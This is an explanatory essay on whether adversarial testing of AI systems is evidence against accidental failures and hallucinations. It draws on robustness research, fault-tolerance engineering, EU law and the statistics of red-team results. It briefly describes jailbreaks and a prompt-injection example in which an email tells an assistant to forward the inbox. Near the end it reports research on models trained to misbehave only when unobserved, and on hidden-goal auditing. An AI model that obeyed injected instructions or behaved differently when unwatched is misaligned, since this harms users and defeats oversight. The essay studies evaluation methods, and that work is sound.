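# Does an AI system that withstands attack also avoid accidents and hallucinations?

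## What is the inference, and where does it come from?

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which a person or program deliberately searches for inputs that make an AI system fail. A bank might pay testers to coax its chatbot into revealing another customer's balance, for example. Such tests have an obvious use in security, but people also read the results as evidence about how the system will behave when nobody is attacking it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning models against attack. They wrote that if a powerful adversary deliberately tries and fails to make a system misbehave, "we have strong evidence that the system will not misbehave" through any unforeseen randomness either.

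They wanted an adversary because random testing is nearly blind to rare failures. Take a system that fails once in a billion tries. After a million random tests, the chance of having seen even one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0009995,$$

or just under 0.1%. The rest of the time the tester ends up with a spotless record, exactly like the record of a system that never fails. Raising the chance of a single sighting to 95% would take about three billion tests. An adversary who can work out where the weak spot lies doesn't have to wait for it to turn up.

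The logic behind the claim fits in one formula. Ordinary testing estimates a model's average loss $L(f(x),y)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to an input $x$, $y$ is the right answer, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model was. For the adversarial counterpart, Carlini and colleagues give

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker may replace $x$ with any $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, and picks the one with the highest loss. Because the attacker may also leave $x$ unchanged, the average of these worst-case losses can never be smaller than the average loss on the original inputs, although testers can usually only approximate the maximum. Extending this result to accidents in the world requires four more conditions: the attacker must have been free to create the situations that cause accidents, the test must count the same events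 as failures, the search must be good enough to find a failure that exists, and whatever stopped the attacker must still operate when there is no attacker.

### Terms

- A *threat model* states the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. For an image classifier it might say that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows every parameter of the model, and may change each pixel only by some tiny amount.
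- An *accidental failure* is a harmful or wrong output or action that nobody was trying to cause, as when a program with orders to tidy a folder deletes the only copy of a contract.
- A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place.
- A *jailbreak* is an input that someone writes to make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. An early one against ChatGPT had the user pose as a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should not say.
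- An *agent* is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. An assistant that reads and sends a person's email is an agent.
- A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads while working for someone else. An incoming email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks. Hallucinations are normally accidents, since the user was asking for the truth. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the two under separate headings: malicious use, which is intentional harm, and malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Its definition of red-teaming, a common name for adversarial evaluation, covers both, since red teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations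 and potential misuse. When the same team produces evidence under both headings, it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that adversarial testing also covers accidents could mean any of these:

- *The guarantee*: a system that passes the adversarial evaluation has no accidents.
- *The ranking*: of two systems, the one that scores better under attack has fewer accidents.
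- *The reverse*: a system that fails under attack will have accidents.

These claims need quite different support. The guarantee depends on an argument about what the attacker was able to try, and one accident in a system that passed is enough to refute it. The 2019 statement is close to the guarantee, but its wording is "strong evidence", which is weaker than "no accidents" and much easier to defend.

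The ranking is a statistical claim. Testing it means measuring many systems both under attack and in ordinary use, then checking whether they rank in the same order. The ranking could hold even if every system on the market fell to some attack, though the guarantee would then apply to none of them. It could also fail badly among systems that all do fairly well under attack, if they differ mainly in how often they make mistakes on ordinary requests.

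The guarantee covers only systems that pass, so it doesn't follow that a system that fails will have accidents. In the earlier example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, an attacker might find the fatal input in an afternoon. A service that handles a thousand random requests a day would expect to hit that failure by chance about once in 2,700 years, while one that handles a billion a day would expect to hit it daily. The attack succeeds in both cases, so neither operator can infer from it how often failures will happen by chance.

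The 2019 guide does contain a sentence that resembles the reverse claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that cannot withstand small changes to its input will almost certainly lack robustness under more realistic threat models too. A more realistic threat model still includes an attacker, so this is a prediction of further successful attacks, and applying it to accidents requires another inference.

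### From catastrophic failures to chatbots

By early 2018, some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had their own reason to care about the worst case. A powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails, so good average performance was not enough. They distinguished *benign* failures, in which the system performs poorly in a situation it cannot handle, from *malign* failures, in which it remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. Despite the name, a benign failure can still be a disaster if the stakes are high.

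Benign failures can occur in both accidents and attacks, since a system may simply behave erratically or an outside attacker may exploit its confusion. If the same incompetence causes both, there is some reason to hope that we can learn about both from one test. The proposed test was to train an adversary to look for inputs that cause a catastrophe, hope that none existed if it found none, and train the system on any it did find. The acknowledged weakness is that failures the adversary missed may still arise naturally.

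Worst-case testing, however, was aimed at malign failures. Even its early advocates thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every benign failure in the worst case. An invented court case or a deleted contract is usually a benign failure in this sense, so anyone who offers worst-case testing as protection against these expects more of it than those advocates did. Researchers also apply the same reasoning by treating the model itself as the attacker and asking whether its safeguards would hold if it were trying to defeat them.

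The first experiments that fit the inference well came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) started from the problem of rare failures. They imagined a car company for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying.

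The researchers instead searched for failures. They tested two simulated agents, one that drove a car around a track and one that kept a humanoid body on its feet, and counted hitting a wall or falling as a catastrophic failure. Weaker versions of each agent, saved from earlier in its training, had failed far more often, and the researchers used those failures to train a predictor of which starting conditions were dangerous. The adversary then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

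In the median case, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training. The adversary needed about 33 episodes to find one. Across the agents tested, adversarial search reduced the number of episodes needed by a median factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for the car. Search time for the humanoid dropped from 77 hours to about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

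This is a good case for the inference because Uesato and colleagues restricted their adversary to choosing starting conditions from the distribution on which the agent trained. Every failure it found was therefore an accident that could also have happened by chance, and the adversary was a faster way to find such accidents. The method does assume that the finished agent fails in ways related to those of its weaker predecessors. If it has developed a new way of failing, the predictor may misdirect the search.

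A few months later, in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) compared adversarial testing to red-teaming in software. They said explicitly that it covers not only malicious attacks but also failures that arise naturally, for instance because a model has not generalised. Their example was an agent that matched average human performance at finding its way through three-dimensional mazes. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which it was likely to fail, but a deliberate search found surprisingly simple mazes in which it never reached the goal. A user could have given it one of those mazes without meaning to make it fail.

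The idea then moved to language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for studying inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The first is that real adversaries exist. The second is to learn how the system behaves in the worst case, as one might test a self-driving car under the most hostile conditions without believing that anyone would try to crash it. Their own work was mainly for the second reason. They looked for any valid input that achieved their goal, without a particular practical attacker in mind.

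So the motive stayed the same when the work moved from simulated robots to chatbots, but the set-up changed in two ways that matter a good deal for accidents. First, the attacker in their text experiments could alter up to 30 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and the result did not have to make sense. Much of what such an attacker tries is gibberish that no honest user would type. Second, the definition of failure was narrow. An attack succeeded if the model's output contained a chosen toxic word, a test the researchers picked because a computer can run it easily. In the driving simulator, any crash counted as a failure, whatever caused it, but this word check would pass a polite answer full of invented court cases.

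The text attacks of the day often failed against models with safety training, but Carlini and colleagues warned against treating those failures as proof that the models would stay well behaved under adversarial inputs.

### How engineering and law treat the two

Engineers who work on dependable computers have long treated attacks and accidents in one framework while listing their causes separately. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as including reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security shares availability and integrity with dependability, and adds confidentiality. For example, a hospital database that has gone offline is unavailable whether a criminal flooded it with requests or a digger cut the cable.

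In this vocabulary, a *fault* is the cause, an *error* is the bad internal state it produces, and a *failure* is a departure from correct service that a user can notice. Since the early 1990s, the field's lists of faults have included both intentional ones, such as malicious logic and intrusions, and accidental ones, such as physical damage and design mistakes. An engineer who shows that the database survives a flood of hostile requests has dealt with one fault, but still needs a backup for the cable.

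The European Union's AI Act makes a similar separation in Article 15, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes, for example, remote biometric identification. Paragraph 4, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that come from dealing with people or with other systems. A confused user would fall under this paragraph, which lists redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Paragraph 5 sets out different remedies for attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

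These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. There is also little official guidance on how to test for compliance with either paragraph. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development.

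The 2026 amendments left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but added a provision that bears directly on the inference. Under the new Article 42(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The provider must still show separately that the system copes with errors and faults.

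## When does resisting an attacker guarantee resisting accidents?

In some systems, one attack test would cover accidents too, although European law requires separate evidence about them. This is because the average harm from a set of possible changes can't exceed the harm from the worst one. Suppose a machine reads the postcodes on envelopes, and a tester may smudge one character on each. The tester tries every possible smudge on 100 envelopes and causes a misreading on three. If rain smudges one character on each of those envelopes instead, the machine will misread at most three, because the tester has already tried every smudge the rain could make and none caused a misreading on the other 97.

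To put this in symbols, write $S(x)$ for everything the attacker may do to an input $x$. Let $F(x,a)$ equal 1 if the system fails when $a$ happens to $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. If an accident $a$ is random but always falls within $S(x)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[F(x,a)\big]\;\le\;\max_{a\in S(x)}F(x,a).$$

Averaging both sides over all inputs shows that the accident rate is no higher than the failure rate under the worst permitted action. The tester doesn't need to know how often it rains or which characters the rain tends to hit. This is a big advantage over ordinary testing, where those frequencies have to be roughly right.

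Real accidents don't all stay within the attacker's limits. *Coverage*, written $c$, is the share of the situations arising in use that the attacker was also free to create, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. Let $m$ be the failure rate that remains inside the covered situations, and $u$ the failure rate outside them. Then

$$\text{accident rate}=c\,m+(1-c)\,u\;\le\;(1-c)+c\,m,$$

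because $u$ can't be more than 1.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, with coverage $c=0.998$, and the defence never fails in the covered situations, so $m=0$. The other 2,000 requests a day fall outside the test, which doesn't rule out that all of them fail. If 30% of them fail, there are 600 failures a day. Better defences against the same attacker can't reduce that number, since $m$ is already zero. To guarantee no more than one failure a day, the operator would need coverage of 0.999999.

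### Four conditions

The inequality is only arithmetic, but its inputs are hard to determine. The four conditions address this, and if any one of them fails, the conclusion no longer follows.

*Coverage* can fail simply because a user writes in another language. A railway tests its booking assistant with every kind of devious message in English, and the assistant never sells a ticket for the wrong time. Then a German passenger asks for a train at "halb drei", which means half past two, and gets a ticket for half past three. The testers searched well and counted the right mistake, but they were not allowed to write in German, so their test did not cover the passenger's request.

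Without a *shared failure definition*, a test can miss harm. For example, testers of a pharmacy chatbot might record a failure only if it explains how to make a poison. If it tells a parent to give a small child an adult dose of a painkiller, the testers may see that answer and still mark it as a pass. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues note that people defending against malware may care only about malicious programs that a detector classifies as harmless. By that measure, a detector that deletes every file has a perfect score, even though it also deletes the company's payroll software.

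*Search strength* is how likely the evaluation is to find a failure within the threat model. Suppose a ticket machine charges double when someone buys exactly 17 tickets on 29 February. The testers could choose any date and any number of tickets, but they tried a few hundred combinations and missed this one. On the next leap day, a school party buys 17 tickets and is charged double.

The fourth condition is a *shared safeguard*, one that protects honest users as well as stopping attackers. Suppose a bank's assistant sends money to the wrong person whenever two payees have the same surname. Testers who suspect this open a new account and add two payees called Jones, but the bank's fraud system flags the account's unusual activity and freezes it before any money moves. An honest customer with two friends called Jones has an old account and a normal history, so the fraud system doesn't freeze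 it and the assistant pays the wrong friend.

In the formula, the first condition sets $c$, and the second sets which events $m$ counts. The third determines whether $m$ is as low as the test suggests, and the fourth determines whether the same $m$ applies in ordinary use.

Coverage trades off against search strength. A tester who may send a chatbot any English message of up to 100 characters has complete coverage of such messages, provided that only the message matters. But an English keyboard has 95 printable characters, which makes about $6\times10^{197}$ possible messages. Nobody can search more than a tiny fraction of them, so a test in which the attacker could type anything is less reassuring than it sounds. A tester who may only swap one word for a synonym can try every option, but will cover very little of what customers type.

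Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a different list of requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test. The test must be large enough to detect a difference that matters, its inputs must represent those of deployment, and the robustness it measures must extend to inputs outside the test. The first requirement is close to search strength. The second is stricter than coverage, since the postcode tester's smudges had to include everything rain might do but didn't have to resemble typical rain. An evaluator can therefore do without a representative sample only if the search is thorough enough to replace it. Kaur treats every harm rate as relative to a scoring rule, rather than setting a separate condition for the failure definition. A stricter judge therefore produces a higher rate from the same model.

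### Codes with an exact guarantee

Nobody can calculate $c$ for a chatbot with much confidence, but calculating it for an error-correcting code takes only a few lines. Such codes add extra bits to a message so that a receiver can repair damage. For example, the (7,4) Hamming code (MacKay, 2003) stores four bits of data in a block of seven. Each of the three extra bits makes the number of 1s even in a different group of four bits.

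The data 1000, for instance, becomes 1000101. If the second bit flips, the receiver gets 1100101 and finds an odd number of 1s in the first two groups and an even number in the third. Only the second bit belongs to both of the first two groups and not to the third, so the receiver flips it back. Each of the seven possible single flips produces a different pattern, so the receiver can undo any of them, whether the cause was a scratch on the disk or a saboteur who could flip only one bit per block and chose the most damaging one.

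Random damage has no such limit. If each bit flips independently with probability 1%, the chance of two or more flips in a block is

$$1-0.99^7-7(0.01)(0.99)^6\approx 0.00203.$$

So the coverage is about 0.998, as in the example of the million requests, and $m=0$. Here the pessimistic assumption that everything outside the coverage fails is exactly right. MacKay shows that when two bits flip, the receiver flips a third, correct bit, leaving three errors instead of two. About 2,030 blocks in every million will come out wrong.

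For small flip rates $f$, the share of blocks beyond repair is close to $21f^2$, because there are 21 ways to choose two bits out of seven. At a flip rate of 0.1%, only about 21 blocks in a million are beyond repair, while at 10%, about 15% of all blocks are. The code and the saboteur's chances are the same at every flip rate; only the environment changes, and the attack test didn't measure it.

Among codes that only detect damage, the method that better withstands attack can be slightly worse against common accidents. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats a message as a long binary number and adds $r$ bits so that the whole thing divides exactly by a number the sender and receiver have agreed on. If the receiver finds a remainder, the message has been damaged. According to the University of Maryland's *Checksumming*, this catches every burst of errors up to $r$ bits long, so a 32-bit check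 catches any burst of up to 32 bits.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is close to useless against an attacker, because calculating it involves no secret. Anyone who changes the message can work out a new check to match. Packt's *MAC versus CRC*, a textbook section with a short program for an 8-bit CRC, lists several two-byte messages that share one check value. Each value belongs to 256 of the 65,536 possible two-byte messages, and finding them takes a moment. WEP, the original security scheme for Wi-Fi, relied on an encrypted 32-bit CRC to protect messages from tampering, but an attacker could flip chosen bits in the encrypted message and then flip the right bits of the check to match, without learning the key.

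A message authentication code also attaches a short check to the message, but calculates it with a secret key. With a good 32-bit code, a forger without the key has about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing the right value. Accidental damage has the same chance of going undetected, even if it is a single flipped bit, which a CRC would always catch. If a million messages a day had short bursts of damage, the authentication code would miss about one every 12 years, and the CRC would miss none.

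Resistance to forgery does make missed accidents very rare, which is all that most people need. But ranking the two methods by their resistance to attack would give the wrong order for detecting short bursts of errors. An encrypted web page usually travels with both kinds of check.

### Surviving traitors but not a shared bug

One problem in distributed computing is to get several computers to agree on a value when some of them may be faulty. A computer with a *Byzantine* fault may do anything at all, including giving different answers to different neighbours. This is perhaps the broadest threat model in engineering. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that it takes $3f+1$ computers to survive $f$ such faults, so coping with one faulty computer takes four. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough.

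With three generals, suppose that a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying, because he would hear the same things in either case. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives a procedure for four generals in which each lieutenant passes on the commander's order to the other two and then goes with the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each honest one still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants have the same three reports, so they at least make the same decision.

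The proof holds whatever the traitor does, so it also covers breakdowns. Broken hardware can have the same effect as a traitor even when nobody is attacking. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty unit that sends a weak signal down a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. A system designed to withstand traitors would handle this fault, which a designer who considered only computers that crash and go silent would have missed.

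Even so, the guarantee covers only a limited number of faulty computers, and the proof assumes that every loyal general follows the procedure correctly. Suppose all four machines run the same program, and each breaks down independently in one hour out of 1,000. Two or more will be down together in about six hours out of a million. If the program also has a bug that crashes all four copies at once in one hour out of 10,000, the bug takes the system down in 100 hours out of a million, about 17 times as often as separate breakdowns would. A tester who could take over any one machine and make it do anything would not discover this.

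Lamport and colleagues also separate accidents from attacks when they discuss signatures, which prevent one computer from forging another's messages. To guard against random malfunction, they suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and using the remainder after dividing by some power of two as the signature. With a secret number of 5 and a divisor of 16, the message 3 gets the signature 15. A broken machine is unlikely to produce the right signature if the divisor is large. But anyone who sees the message 3 with the signature 15 can work out that the secret is 5, so they refer the reader to cryptography for protection against what they call "malicious intelligence".

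### Programs that fail together

The obvious remedy for a shared bug is *N-version programming*, in which different people write the program separately, and all the versions are run and their outputs put to a vote. The method depends on the versions failing independently. The Airbus A310 was using the idea by the mid-1980s. It compared the outputs of two programs in the system that controlled its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they differed by too much.

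Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered the same faults out of every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a trusted reference program.

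The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same case is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j).$$

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the versions failed independently, more than one would fail in about 127 of the million tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight versions failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen significance level.

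The students ran into the same difficulties without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two ways this can happen. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

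The experiment used one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers and programs of no more than 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson said their result showed that N-version programming was less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was worthless. Proponents of the method still objected strongly enough that the two researchers published a reply.

The same thing happens with AI programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. On a million random cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the vendor often made no difference, since many versions from different systems failed on exactly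 the same inputs. The most common cause was a geometry mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions used the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting did help. The average version failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong support for the method, and a two-thirds reduction is worth having if extra versions are easy to produce. But if the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed only about 0.3 times in the million, going by their figures. They also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but 10,296 of those groups included at least two of the 27 versions that were flawless on their own, so they could not have lost a vote.

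*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same across 224 programming problems and 12 models, a broader basis for a general conclusion than one missile program. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, that figure dropped below 30%. So if a developer asks a second copy of a model to check the first copy's work, it will probably miss many of the same mistakes.

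These experiments show that, at moderate failure rates, it is possible to measure how independent two safeguards are and include the result in the calculation. But Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion hours, and checking that directly would take more than a million years of running time.

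## How much does an unsuccessful attack prove?

An attacker who fails leaves two possibilities open. The system may have no weakness that the rules of the test let anyone exploit, or it may have one that this attacker missed. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write $L$ for the true average worst-case loss and $\hat L(f)$ for what testers report instead, the loss against one particular attacker $f$. Since no attacker can do more than the worst permitted damage,

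$$\hat L(f)\le L,$$

and any error makes the system look safer than it is. They call the gap $L-\hat L(f)$ the system's *obscurity* to that attacker.

A defence's accuracy can be far higher under a weak attack than under a strong one. One defence for image classifiers used a second network to clean up each image first, and it won a competition against more than 100 attackers who didn't know which defence they faced. When an attack targeted the classifier without its cleaner, the defence still classified 75% of altered images correctly. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the cleaner and the classifier together, accuracy fell to zero. Of the five defences they re-examined, four ended up with accuracy of about 10% or less. The fifth, a classifier trained on attacked images, stayed near 50%. For only 0.2% of images, the first attack failed and a second, quite different attack succeeded. That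 is decent evidence that the first attack was strong, although two attacks can miss the same weakness.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that when a test finds no weaknesses in a system, it is more useful to ask whether the test would have found them if they existed.

An unsuccessful attack may not rule out rare failures, however good the testers are. In 2018, alignment researchers illustrated the difficulty by supposing that it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. At that rate, the 16th takes about 18 hours and the 25th more than a year, and searching a million times as long finds only about 20 more. The world is far more complicated than any test, and people may use a popular system for a million times as long as anyone tested it, so they will run into kinds of failure that the testers had no realistic chance of finding. The doubling is only an illustration, but if it is even roughly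 right, doubling the testing budget finds only one more failure.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur shows how to calculate the value of a clean result. Suppose that a chatbot gives harmful replies either to 1% of test prompts or to 0.5%, and we want to know which. If the rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent prompts without a harmful reply is $(1-p)^n$. The likelihood ratio compares this chance under the worse rate, $p_u$, with the chance under the better one, $p_s$:

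$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

We multiply our starting odds by $\Lambda_0$ to get our odds after a clean result. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the ratio is about 0.07. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the worse one a probability of about 7%.

If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should move only from 50% to about 44%. The same test result is weaker evidence here because even the worse chatbot would get through all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

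The same result can also set an upper limit on the failure rate. If $(1-p)^n$ is below 5%, a clean result would have been unlikely, so we can reject that $p$ with 95% confidence. The limit is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With no failures in 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A service that received a million such prompts a day could therefore still produce more than 5,700 harmful replies a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about three million clean tests.

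The calculation assumes independent prompts, but testers often write many variations on one template. Kaur estimates that if each template has 25 variations and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a set of prompts provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

A skilled attacker who adapts to the system can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of attacks, but only if the attack breaks unsafe systems much more often than safe ones. Suppose an attack is tried on 100 unsafe models and 100 safe ones, and it breaks 90 of the unsafe models and 10 of the safe ones. Of the 100 models that survive, 10 are unsafe, so a surviving model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If another attack breaks 90 of the unsafe models and 85 of the safe ones, 10 of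 the 25 survivors are unsafe, and the chance is 40%.

Kaur expresses this in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If the attack succeeds against a share $q_1$ of unsafe models and $q_0$ of safe ones, a failed attack is worth

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits. The attack with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 3.17 bits in a single run. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, a run gives 0.58 bits, and even five independent runs add up to only 2.92. If both rates were 0.9, a failed attack would be worth nothing at all. Yet someone who published only the success rate against unsafe models would report 90% every time.

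A run here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has completed one run. For a second independent run, someone has to start from scratch, preferably a different person.

Kaur's rates are invented to show the arithmetic, but some real attacks also fail to separate models with a hidden flaw from models without one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers in that situation. Five control models had no such habit. The researchers tried ten attacks on all ten models. As far as they could measure, each attack produced the bad behaviour equally often in models with and without the habit, so neither a success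 nor a failure would have helped an auditor tell which models had it.

To learn about accidents, the two groups in the formula have to be models that make many mistakes and models that make few. An attack might succeed against nearly every model that will explain how to make a poison and hardly any that won't, but succeed equally often against error-prone and reliable models. If that attack failed, it would be strong evidence that the model won't explain how to make a poison, but no evidence about whether it invents court cases.

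### From attack prompts to ordinary requests

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attack prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another, based on shared words, but only 0.057 to the real queries. The figures based on meaning were 0.19 and 0.055.

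The real queries represent only ordinary use. As Kaur points out, the comparison can't show how closely the attack prompts resemble what real attackers send, and nobody has published a large collection of real attackers' prompts. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to predict misuse. For predicting accidents, though, ordinary use is what matters, and the attack prompts are very different from ordinary queries.

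Attack results might still help predict accidents, because dissimilar prompts could expose the same weakness. But these figures mean that anyone who uses attack results this way has to show the connection. Kaur shows why with a simple counterexample. Let $Q$ be the mix of prompts in the test and $P$ the mix in real use, and suppose the system fails on every prompt in some group $A$ and on no others. If $A$ is almost absent from $Q$ but makes up nearly all of $P$, the system will pass the test but fail on nearly every prompt in real use. For example, an accounting assistant could refuse 520 requests for help with weapons but miscalculate the tax on every customer's return.

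The missing step is a *linking assumption*, a reason to think that results on $Q$ are evidence about $P$. One simple version is that no kind of request is more than $k$ times as common in real use as in the test. The failure rate in real use is then at most $k$ times the rate in the test. With $k=10$, the limit of 0.57% for the test becomes a weak limit of 5.7% for real use. If customers often ask about something that the test left out altogether, no value of $k$ satisfies this assumption. Importance sampling, a method for estimating accident rates from a search, relies on the same ratios between how common requests are in real use and in the test.

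### Planting a flaw on purpose

Medical laboratories test a sample known to contain the virus alongside the patients' samples. If the test misses the virus in this *positive control*, they don't trust the other negative results. An attack needs a positive control too, because we can't calculate $q_1$ without a system that we know is unsafe. Kaur found that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them.

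Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a positive control for image classifiers called the binarization test. They make many altered copies of one image, some with small changes and some with the largest changes the rules allow. Then they replace the classifier's last layer with a new one trained to put these two groups into different classes, and keep the rest of the classifier as it was. Some permitted change is now certain to flip the classifier's answer, and any adequate attack should find one.

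Researchers tested the attacks used to evaluate 13 published defences by running them on versions of the defences with a planted weakness. In 11 cases, the original attack found the weakness too rarely to pass. One attack found it for only 4% of images. The researchers traced this to a mistake in the code, which let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the mistake and ran the attack for longer, it found the weakness every time. The repaired attack also cut the real defence's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

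An attack that passes the control may still be flawed. One faulty evaluation passed even though its attack pushed the classifier away from whatever answer it was giving, right or wrong, and so sometimes corrected its mistakes. The control couldn't reveal this because the modified classifier always starts with the right answer. Planted flaws can also be easier to find than natural ones. If a language model behaves better when it detects a test and the control model doesn't, the control will make the attack look more informative than it is.

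A newer method plants its flaws in the training data. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) took training images that a classifier found hard to place and gave them the wrong label. After training, they identified which of these "canaries" the classifier had learned to mislabel, then looked for a tiny change to each that would bring back the right label. With one standard defence and canaries making up 1% of the training data, they found such a change for 91.10% of the canaries they tested, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal images. Adding canaries hardly changed accuracy under attack on the normal test images, which was 49.43% without them and 51.31% with them.

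The canary test measures something different from the binarization test. Nothing guarantees that a permitted change will bring back a canary's label, so a failure wouldn't show that the attack was weak. The researchers also picked images near the border between two classes, where a classifier's answer should be easiest to change. The canaries do show that similar averages can hide large differences between defences. Three defences had accuracy of about 50% to 53% under attack, but attacks succeeded on anywhere from 64% to 91% of their canaries. Jung and Szyller also tried two defences that come with a mathematical guarantee for each image, and no attack succeeded on a canary within its guaranteed range.

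With language models, the planted flaw can be a hidden goal. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an exercise in which three of four teams of human auditors found the planted goal. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

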